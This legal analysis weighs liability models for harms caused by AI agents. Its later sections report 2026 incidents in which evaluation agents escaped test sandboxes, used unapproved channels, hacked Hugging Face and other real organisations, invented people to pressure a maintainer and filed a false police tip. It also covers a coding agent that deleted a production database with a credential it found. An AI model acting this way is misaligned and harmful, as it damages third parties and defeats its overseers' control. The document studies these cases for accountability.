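A war crimes prosecutor must prove that a human had a guilty mind, and a product liability claimant must usually prove that the design was flawed. Some lawyers and legislators want to drop both requirements for AI agents. Under a mixed model, a court would ask whether the agent's conduct would have been wrongful if a human had acted the same way. If so, the company behind the agent would pay, however carefully it had designed the agent and whatever its staff knew.

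Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an AI agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another person from the class. A human assistant who did that would have wronged both the gym and the other customer. Under the mixed model, both could claim compensation from the AI company without finding out what in the agent's training or permissions led to the hack.

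The mixed model is narrower than strict liability for all harm. In the storage example, the confirmation step still left 25 wrongful deletions per million tasks, and product liability gave those victims nothing. Suppose that in 10 of these the agent described the folder accurately, asked permission, and got a hasty "yes" from the user. A human clerk who did the same would not have been careless, so those victims would have to sue the user. In the other 15, the agent described the folder wrongly or failed to ask, and the company would be liable. At an average loss of $20,000, it would pay $300,000, or 30 cents per task.

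Supporters disagree about which company should pay. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, would treat whoever runs a model as having done what the model did. Google would be liable if it ran the Chinese model Kimi on its own hardware, but Anthropic would be liable if it ran Claude on Google's hardware. In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) regards AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, which in the storage example is the small business. The bills now before Congress mostly target the developer.

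### Where the idea comes from

Vicarious liability already separates the person who does wrong from the person who pays. An employer pays for a driver's carelessness partly because it profits from the driving and can spread the cost. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), however, an English judge told the jury that a master must pay if a servant makes a detour on the master's business, but not if the servant was "going on a frolic of his own".

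An agent that hacks a gym to get its user into a class is still acting for the user, but one that started mining cryptocurrency mid-task would be on what the law calls a frolic. An employer is generally not liable for an employee's frolic, though the victim can still sue the employee. Nobody can sue an agent, so if the mixed model copied this exception, victims would get nothing when the agent had behaved most strangely.

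Agency law, the source of much of this doctrine, also assumes that an agent can consent to act for someone, which software can't do. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, a law firm's guide, courts will probably ask instead whether the company that deployed the AI authorised the relevant conduct. Since nobody authorised the hack, the company could easily escape liability under that test. The scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay, whose proposal the law firm Jones Walker summarises, offer a way round this problem by separating legal status from attribution. A court could then attribute an AI system's conduct to a person or company without treating the system as a legal person.

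Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, the American relative of *Rylands v Fletcher*, would need no such step. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not in common use. Blasting is the standard example. Because millions of people use AI agents, a claimant would do better to define the activity as training and releasing frontier models, which only a few companies do. The physical harm requirement is a bigger obstacle, because a lost gym place does not meet it and deleted records may not either.

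Courts also resist this doctrine where care would have prevented the harm. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v American Cyanamid* (1990), a railway tank car leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable, because careful handling could have prevented the leak. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current law courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if they see AI as socially useful. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a model bill that would settle the question by statute, but only for catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems.

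Neither doctrine provides a way to judge whether software behaved wrongly. Negligence law helps because it has never depended much on what the defendant was thinking. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a farmer built a haystack that caught fire and burned down a neighbour's cottages. He argued that he had used his best judgment, but the court held him to the standard of an ordinary prudent person.

Ryan Abbott proposed in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) that courts apply such a standard to automated systems that take over human jobs and do them more safely than people. The supplier would pay if the computer's act fell below the standard, without any examination of the computer's design. Abbott wanted to reduce the liability of companies that make safe machines, because strict product liability would treat a self-driving car more harshly than the human driver it replaced. For an AI agent, the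 same rule could well increase the developer's liability, because design claims in the United States have become much like negligence claims.

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue for a similar standard on different grounds. They say that AI programs have no intentions, so the law should hold them to objective standards of conduct, or presume that they intend the foreseeable results of what they do. For example, American public figures who sue for defamation must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. That rule keeps people from being too afraid to speak, a fear that programs don't have. But Ayres and Balkin then turn the objective standard into a duty for the people who build and use the program to reasonably reduce its risks, so a court would again have to examine safeguards.

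The standard also needs a baseline. A careful human clerk might reasonably fail to check who owned each of 10 million files, but an agent could do it in minutes. An agent may also misread a picture that any human would read correctly. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan calls this the "baseline problem" of "artificial negligence". Human conduct is probably the best place to start, because judges and juries know it, but it would be too lenient wherever agents can easily do better. It is also unclear how to apply it when no human could have done the act.

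### Can an agent break the law with nobody liable?

According to Stanciuc, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, fears that an AI agent could act in ways that would make a human a criminal, "and yet no one could be liable". In the gym case, as in the IMDA group's example of Alice's agent, everyone may have taken reasonable care, which would defeat a negligence claim. The agent's design may also pass the risk-utility test, and no employee did anything wrong for which an employer could be liable. Each defence is reasonable, but together they leave the gym to bear the loss.

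Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. In September 2026 Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), Weil also favours liability, but disagrees with them over whether existing law already makes the creators liable.

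Several scholars think the law can do much of this. Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that ordinary tort principles can resolve many of the difficulties with little or no change, because a court can judge whether the defendant's conduct was reasonable without seeing inside the model. Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) disputes the common claim that an AI system's unpredictability prevents proof of causation. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that fact alone. Under California's AB 316, as *Acting with AI* explains, it is no defence on its own that the AI acted autonomously, whether the defendant built the system, altered it or merely used it.

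None of this closes the gap that Weil describes. AB 316 only removes a defence, so the gym would still have to prove carelessness or a defect. Lior's inference works well for red lights, which careful drivers hardly ever run, but less well if even a careful developer's agents occasionally hack something. Donald Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. It isn't adequate for the losses that remain after everyone has taken care, because negligence law by definition leaves them with the victim.

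The administration's statements go further than the law it relies on. On 9 October its AI task force told developers to report incidents and "remedy any and all harm" (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Negligence law doesn't require a careful company to do that. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it is still unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions. Bessent and Sacks are probably right that existing law covers many harms, including those from obvious carelessness, but the United States doesn't yet have the law that Bessent's sentence to Congress describes when taken literally.

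### The CLAIM Act and the SAFE AI Act

Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of such a law, the CLAIM Act, in October 2026. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. The remedy would be damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care, as Stanciuc reports, so its test results and safeguards would not be a defence.

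Unlike the CLAIM Act, Josh Hawley's two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the AI LEAD Act, mostly require proof of inadequate safeguards, carelessness or a defect. Even so, Hawley's call for new AI rules puts him at odds with the White House and much of his party, according to Roll Call.

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, Hashim and colleagues report. This liability clause is part of a much broader safety bill, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, published in outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. The sponsors are still asking for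 comments before they finish the text.

The clause's scope would depend on what "unintended" means. If it means that neither the developer nor the user wanted the action, the clause covers the gym hack and the deleted folder, the cases where victims now have the weakest claims. It would not cover a hack that a user ordered, but ordinary law already applies to that user. If it means only that the developer did not want the action, the clause also covers deliberate misuse by customers, and the developer's potential liability is far greater.

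Both proposals also need a way to decide which harms create liability. An agent that finds its user a cheaper supplier harms the old supplier, but no one thinks the developer should pay for that. Ordinary tort law excludes such losses because competing for business is not wrongful. A statute that removes the requirement of fault must either list the acts it covers, such as breaking into computers and destroying data, or cover any act that would have been wrongful if a human had done it. The second approach is more flexible, since a list that Congress writes in 2026 would probably omit harmful acts that agents become capable of by 2028.

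### The German ruling on Google's AI summaries

Some courts have already come close to the mixed model in cases about statements. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. As Schneier recounts, the court rejected the defences that users can check the facts themselves and generally know not to trust AI blindly. It held that the summaries were "above all an expression of Google's business activities". On that reasoning, a summary is Google's own statement, just as an article is a newspaper's, so a person it defames doesn't have to show what went wrong in the model.

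A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised a passenger a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Its formal finding, though, was that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and it reached that finding with hardly any evidence about how the chatbot worked.

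These decisions are weaker precedents for agents than they may seem. The law has long held publishers responsible for what they publish, so a court needs no new theory to hold Google responsible for a summary on its own page. But an agent's break-in isn't a statement, so that rule doesn't cover it. Google also both develops and runs its model, so the German court didn't have to choose between developer and operator. If a restaurant review site published summaries from another company's model, a court following the same reasoning would hold the site responsible.

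The possible cost is large. Schneier calculates that if the summaries are wrong 10% of the time and Google handles 5 trillion searches a year, they produce about 16,000 errors every second. That figure is too high because not every search produces an AI summary. Most errors harm nobody, but the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

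### Is a model's act separate from its design?

An argument for making the developer pay starts from how a trained model works. A model does not follow a rule that fixes one action for each situation. Its weights give every possible action a probability, which depends on the situation, and the system then picks an action. In symbols, the chance of an act is

P(act | weights, operator's settings, user's instruction, everything else the agent reads)

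Each act is thus an instance of a disposition that the developer's training produced. An employer, by contrast, hires someone whose character other people have already formed. If the developer shaped an AI's tendency to delete old folders, then a deletion is in a sense the design in operation, and there is little point in asking whether the act or the framework caused the harm.

That is a good reason to attribute the act to the developer, but it does not show that the developer did anything wrong. Suppose one agent wrongfully deletes strangers' records in 1 task in 100 and another does so in 1 in 10,000. A task picked at random is 100 times more likely to end in a wrongful deletion with the first agent than with the second, so a deletion in that task would be strong evidence that the agent was the first kind. But victims sue only after a deletion, and over a million tasks even the better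 agent will produce about 100 of them. One lawsuit therefore reveals almost nothing about the agent's disposition unless the court also knows how many tasks went well.

Investigators can sometimes measure an AI agent's disposition directly, which they could never do with a human employee. If they have the same weights, settings and files, they can run the task 10,000 times and count the deletions. This again separates the act from the framework, because an agent with an excellent record may still have acted wrongly on the day in question. The mixed model would still make the company pay for that act.

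The developer controls only the weights, though. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that an agent's goals emerge from its training, the operator's standing instructions, the user's prompts and its accumulated memories, and that no human fully controls or observes all of these inputs. Invented figures for the storage agent illustrate how much the inputs other than training could matter.

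| Conditions | Wrongful deletions | Share that would not have happened under the first row's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request, confirmation step on | 1 in 40,000 tasks | – |
| Ordinary request, operator has switched confirmation off | 1 in 10,000 | 75% |
| Confirmation off, and the user writes "delete all you can, don't ask" | 1 in 100 | 99.75% |
| User orders the agent to wipe the second company's records | 9 in 10 | More than 99.9% |

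The figures in the last column partly reflect how readily the model obeys, and the developer trained it to obey, so they do not clear the developer in the bottom two rows, though they seem to. A model that refused nine times out of ten would have destroyed far fewer records after the same order. The user's instruction and the model's obedience are both necessary causes, so a percentage cannot measure how much each contributed.

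Asking what a human should have done gives a better answer. A clerk who knowingly obeys an order to destroy someone else's records commits a wrong alongside the boss. If an agent did the same, the developer and the user would both be liable, and a court could divide the damages between them. If the user deceives the agent with a forged letter from the second company, the agent is more like the nurse who unknowingly administers poison. The user alone should pay, because a careful human would have been fooled too. If the trick is a string of nonsense that would never fool a human, the developer should share the cost. Developers would therefore not pay for every trick, but they might pay for many.

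Liability is harder to assign when an operator changes the settings. Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer becomes liable if it intentionally misuses a system "contrary to its intended use", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Switching off the confirmation step is hardly misuse if the developer provided the switch. It would be fairer to make the developer pay the victim first, then let it recover part of the money from an operator that had ignored a clear warning about the setting.

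### Three rival proposals

*Acting with AI*, by Yiheng Yao of Stanford University, would base liability on how the human and the agent divided the work. If the human controls each step, the AI is a tool and ordinary product law applies. If the human sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, or the agent advises and the human acts, courts can borrow rules from contracting and professional malpractice. Yao compares drift, where the agent changes its own goals without checking, to an employee's frolic, and would also apply strict product liability to it.

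In one of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao would ask whether the plan Heyneman shared with the agent ever included a large payment. The interaction log is the main evidence.

This is a good way to divide a loss between a user and a developer. It is less useful to the second company in the storage example, which took no part in the interaction and doesn't have the log. A court could use the mixed model to compensate the victim and then use Yao's approach to decide who bears the cost.

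*Operational Agency*, by Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang, keeps the focus on human fault. They would use features of the AI system as evidence about the people behind it, treating its pursuit of a goal as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. They would then use a graph to map how the developer, fine-tuner, deployer, user and any other AI systems contributed to the harm. In one example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates many other agents that copy protected material on a huge scale.

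The graph would help a court keep track of such a case, but the inference from the software to what a person intended is weak. If an agent persistently tries to get other people's data, that is good evidence of what the agent was doing, but the user may have wanted only a report. The safety architecture is better evidence because people chose it, but judging it raises the same questions as a design-defect claim.

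Arbel and colleagues would make the agents themselves accountable. They observe that liability for humans works badly when an agent acts without asking or telling anyone, and that it may be hard even to establish which agent did what. Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its acts would need a digital certificate tying it to the company and its owners. The agents would need the company's money and computing power to achieve their goals, so they would have a reason to avoid paying damages.

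Roman law had something similar. A slave could trade with a fund called the *peculium*, and creditors could claim from the master up to the value of the fund, or in full if the master had ordered the deal. This kind of cap is a weakness in an A-corp, because an owner who puts in only $1,000 leaves a victim with little to collect. Arbel and colleagues would let victims pursue human owners who could reasonably have prevented the harm, but courts would then again have to decide whether the owner was at fault. The proposal also assumes that agents respond rationally to the threat of losing resources. That may be truer of future agents than of one that deletes a folder by mistake.

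The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* proposes another way to direct the law at agents, which is to give them legal duties but no rights, so that a court could find that an agent had broken the law. A commenter on the LessWrong post would ban a model family from use for a time after a serious crime, as a kind of prison sentence. Another commenter replied that the ban would also hit every business that had built a product on the model, perhaps because of a stranger's odd prompt. Another objection in the thread was that any model can be coerced into doing something illegal, so the rule would in effect ban all AI models. Desai (2026) doubts that rules for humans suit software at all, and argues that ordinary software engineering can restrain agents in ways arguably stronger than how the law disciplines human agents. That may be true when a shop's website limits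 what a buyer's agent can do, but it is less reassuring when the agent's first response to a limit is to look for a way around it.

### Open-weight models, insurance and small developers

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot monitor, correct or recall the copies. Axios asks who should pay if a business builds an agent on such a model, runs it in the cloud and harms another company. Lior would put primary responsibility on frontier developers in many cases, with a share for companies that host or deploy a model when their choices contribute to the harm. The disposition argument suggests a similar division, in which the developer should answer for how the model behaves as released and anyone who retrains it for the change.

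Collecting the money would be harder. The developers of Kimi and DeepSeek are in China, where an American judgment would be difficult to enforce. If the person who runs the model is liable instead, they may have no assets, or may set up a shell company to hold the liability, as one commenter on the LessWrong post predicted. No liability rule fully solves this problem, which is a strong argument for controls on dangerous open-weight models before release.

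Insurance would help with ordinary losses. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, identifies foreseeability and causation as the main legal difficulties for insurers. The mixed model would ease both a little, because an insurer could estimate how often an agent does something wrongful without predicting how a jury will judge its design. But insurers rely on accidents being largely independent, as car crashes are, and a single flaw in an AI model could cause losses at all 10,000 businesses that use it at the same time.

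The largest harms can't be insured. On the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil said that no plausible policy could cover an accident that killed a million people. At $10 million per death, the damages would be $10 trillion. After an even worse disaster, there might be no working courts. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) considers no-fault compensation schemes, which could pay victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. Such a fund could cover losses too large for one company to pay, but not losses too large for the whole industry.

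Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas argues that a patchwork of state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Weil (2025) replied to him in *The Case for AI Liability*. Frazier's objection has some force against the mixed model, because Google could absorb a $20 million judgment that would bankrupt a start-up. But many small AI companies build applications on somebody else's model. The Future of Life Institute complains that frontier developers use contracts to push liability onto these companies, which have little ability to test or fix the model. A law that made the frontier developer pay, and stopped it from shifting the liability by contract, would protect these small companies.

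Small companies that train their own models would need different treatment. Congress could exempt companies below some level of computing power or revenue, but their victims would be no better off than today. Compulsory insurance, which most drivers already need, would protect victims and let small developers pay premiums in proportion to the risk. A start-up might not be able to afford the premium for a capable hacking agent, which would be reasonable if the price reflected the danger rather than insurers' guesswork.

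## How would each model treat the AI break-ins of 2026?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, each disclosed that AI agents in their hacking tests had attacked real people or companies. Their reports contain much of the evidence a court would need, including admissions that few defendants would volunteer.

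### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents broke into its systems during a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must find and exploit flaws in assigned software. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the test environment was supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for answers elsewhere.

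The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also obtained passwords and other credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

For a lawyer, the weeks before the attack matter at least as much:

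- In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through an unapproved channel and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to a running ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline and closed the routes it knew about.
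- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. After a separate alert on 19 July, OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began, and told the public a day later.

OpenAI had software that monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

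### Anthropic's incidents, the UK test and the police tip

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In August it found a fourth incident while collecting records for METR, and disclosed it in September. The fourth incident had happened in January, so it went unnoticed for about seven months.

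All four incidents took place in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack. The table draws on Anthropic's September assessment.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
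|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one to enter a security company's database | Kept writing that everything was simulated, despite strong evidence |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
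| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Decided that the internet was a replica, then stopped on realising that it was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude wrote. It now also blamed misalignment, specifically biased reasoning about the evidence and a reckless willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a task. That change matters legally because it moves part of the fault from the test's configuration to the model.

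AISI's *Incident Report* explains that in the UK incident, the institute deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' safety filters to measure what the models could do at their most capable. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

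The instructions in some runs wrongly implied that the task could not be solved within the rules, though Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs where it had what it needed. AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, contained it within about an hour and published its report on 4 August. It found no resulting harm.

In another incident, in July, a much weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed this and other unintended actions on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

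Neither the police tip nor the UK incident would support much of a lawsuit. The crime of false reporting requires a person who knows the report is false, and damages require a loss. Even strict liability would achieve little if the only loss was a few minutes of a detective's time. Yet a false lead in a murder case could have done serious harm, and the police objected largely to the delay. Only a duty to monitor agents and report incidents, whether or not anyone gets hurt, deals with that. California's reporting rule would probably not have covered the tip, because it defines a critical safety incident narrowly.

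### Five legal claims over Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face caused harm, and OpenAI has admitted most of the facts. The results below are predictions, mostly under American law.

| Claim | What the prosecutor, victim or regulator must prove | Main evidence | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking charge | A person intentionally accessed Hugging Face's computers without permission | No sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted the break-in or knew of it as it happened | Fails |
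| Negligence | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, causation, and a kind of loss that the law compensates | Warnings from late May, the decision to resume testing, and monitoring that OpenAI had but did not use | Strong on carelessness, uncertain on duty and loss |
| Design defect | OpenAI sold or distributed a defective product | A much safer setup existed, but the main model was an internal prototype | Probably fails, because OpenAI had not distributed it |
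| Breach of a safety-framework duty | OpenAI departed from its published framework (California) or did too little about systemic risk (EU) | OpenAI's account of the signals it missed | A penalty is possible, but Hugging Face gets nothing |
| Strict liability for the agent's act | OpenAI's agents did something that would have been wrongful for a human | OpenAI's admissions and both companies' logs | Would succeed, but no American statute clearly provides for it yet |

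The hacking charge fails because it requires a human who intended the access, and nobody seems to have meant to enter Hugging Face's systems for any reason. Cybersecurity Dive quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as believing that there was "no malicious intent" at OpenAI, but the offence doesn't require malice. A prosecutor would rely most on the decision of 27 June not to stop the test. At that point, though, the responders knew of agents moving around OpenAI's own network, and a company may allow that.

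The agents' written reasoning is the nearest thing to a guilty mind in this case. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" but still thought about the goal. Others refused to take part, and one called the conduct "clearly unethical". The first message would be strong evidence of knowledge if an employee had written it, but an agent's message is evidence of OpenAI's state of mind only if somebody at OpenAI read it in time.

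Hugging Face's best claim under existing law is negligence. OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have triggered a faster response. It resumed testing two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service, before its leaders understood what the agents had been doing there. When a company tests how well its agents can hack, and those agents have already reached the internet without permission, a break-in at an outside company is the type of harm to expect. It therefore matters little that the exact route into Hugging Face was hard to foresee.

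OpenAI would have some serious answers. It had patched the routes it knew about, and the agents then used flaws unknown to both OpenAI and the software's maker. It ran the tests to find out which safeguards its models would need before release. AISI says open internet access and disabled filters were common in such tests, but *The T.J. Hooper* established that common practice is only evidence of reasonable care. The purpose of the tests justifies only some of OpenAI's choices. Filters that make a model refuse to hack would spoil a test of its hacking ability, but monitoring the test or putting a better barrier between the agents and the internet would not change the score.

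Causation would be harder for Hugging Face to prove than OpenAI's statement about its monitoring suggests. The version of the monitors that would have caught the agents includes improvements OpenAI made using what it learned from the attack, so OpenAI could not have switched it on in July. Hugging Face would need to know how the older version performed. It would also face the argument that its own flaws, and credentials its users had left exposed, contributed to the break-in. A jury could reduce the damages to reflect Hugging Face's share of the fault, though users' mistakes might not count as Hugging Face's own.

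Hugging Face's biggest obstacle may be the type of loss it suffered. Its main expenses were presumably investigation and rebuilding, and American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses when the two sides had no prior relationship. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by businesses that had lost income after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, because they had suffered no injury or property damage. Hugging Face is in a better position than those businesses because the agents altered its servers directly, but it would still have to persuade a court that this counts as property damage.

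Some of OpenAI's reforms would be hard to use against it. The company now requires monitoring of such tests, and expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant generally cannot use improvements made after an accident to prove carelessness or a defect, because companies would otherwise hesitate to make them. The claimant can use them to show that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes that. Many courts also admit the findings of a company's investigation, which they distinguish from the repairs that followed.

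The outside review that OpenAI commissioned does not cover the period that matters most for negligence. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That excludes what the team noticed in May, the on-call advice in June and the discovery of 5 July. Hugging Face could demand messages and documents about these earlier events in a lawsuit.

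#### Did OpenAI put a product on the market?

A design-defect claim against OpenAI would be well supported in one respect, but product liability might not apply. OpenAI found that running its models with ChatGPT's surrounding software and standing instructions could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold, which would be excellent evidence of a reasonable alternative design. But American product liability applies to those who sell or otherwise distribute products, and OpenAI had built the main model as a prototype for a small number of its own researchers. OpenAI's own activity harmed Hugging Face, much as Elaine Herzberg was killed by a car that Uber was testing rather than one it had sold.

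GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack, was a commercial product, but OpenAI was running it with weaker safeguards than the version it sold. Hugging Face could argue that the tendency to attack outsiders lies in the weights, which are the same in both versions. OpenAI would answer that the safeguards are part of the design it sells. That answer is fairly convincing, and it means that product liability covers frontier models only after release, even though developers test the models' most dangerous abilities before then.

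#### Framework duties and the agents' own conduct

SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including the risk that those models get around oversight. California's attorney general would have to compare OpenAI's promises on this point with what it did in June and July. The state's reporting rule may not have covered the attack, unless the models deceived OpenAI to defeat its controls and materially increased catastrophic risk.

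The case would be short under the mixed model that the CLAIM Act and similar proposals would adopt, because a human contractor who did what the agents did would have wronged Hugging Face, and OpenAI admits that the agents were its own. Unless the statute ruled out the frolic defence, OpenAI might argue that some agents had drifted from their assigned tasks into helping the group, and one agent did write that it had "diverged" in this way.

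The mixed model would be harder to apply to Anthropic's incidents, because the instructions had misled the models. A human security tester who honestly and reasonably believed a network was a simulation would not have been careless. Opus 4.7 clearly fails that comparison, because a competent tester who knows a company is real checks for permission before attacking it. Mythos 5 fails it too, because a careful person would have taken the evidence seriously. The internal research model has the best case. It investigated whether its surroundings were real and stopped when it found that they were, although a careful tester would have reached that answer sooner.

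Negligence would produce a less varied result for Anthropic's victims. The misconfiguration is ordinary carelessness, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Anthropic and its partner would argue about which of them should have checked the connection. Discovering the January incident promptly would probably have exposed the problem before the later ones.

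### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Commission may be the first regulator to test these questions. In October 2026 its AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) adds that the office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. The Commission was still assessing their replies on 6 December, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines.

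Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies. Some rely on Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development of an AI model before it reaches the market or enters service. That describes OpenAI's prototype well, but the same paragraph excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption. The drafters were thinking of deliberate trials outside a laboratory, so the Commission would have to argue that a test becomes a real-world test once the agents get out. That would stretch the wording, but it fits the exception's purpose of protecting outsiders from experiments.

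The Commission has a simpler argument if a model was already on sale. The duties to assess and reduce systemic risk already apply to that model, and a developer can hardly suspend them by running it in a test. GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack may therefore matter more to the Commission than it would to an American court.

Timing could also cause trouble for the Commission, because its power to fine these developers began on 2 August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and after Anthropic's first disclosure. The duties had been in force for a year by then, but the companies could object to fines for what they did in July. Weaknesses in monitoring or reporting that continued into August would be a safer basis for a penalty.

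### PocketOS and an agent on the market

Most of these obstacles disappear when the agent is a product that people are using for ordinary work. In April 2026, Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of the rental platform PocketOS. It was not running in a laboratory, nobody had disabled its safety filter for a hacking test, and its suppliers had clearly put their software on the market.

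According to a public account by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it hit a login problem. It decided to delete a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway, and did so with an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. Railway's system did not require confirmation, and it kept the backups on the same volume. Railway later recovered the data.

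At least four companies could have prevented the loss:

- **Railway, the cloud provider**, could have delayed the deletion or stored the backups elsewhere. Both precautions are cheap and have little to do with AI, since a tired human with the same token could have done the same damage.
- **Cursor's maker** decided when the agent had to ask for approval. It could have required approval for irreversible actions, or stopped the agent from using credentials it had not received for the task.
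- **PocketOS, the customer**, left a powerful token where an agent could find it and had no recent backup with another provider. It could fairly answer that it did not know how much the token allowed.
- **Anthropic, the model developer**, trained the model that guessed when it should have asked.

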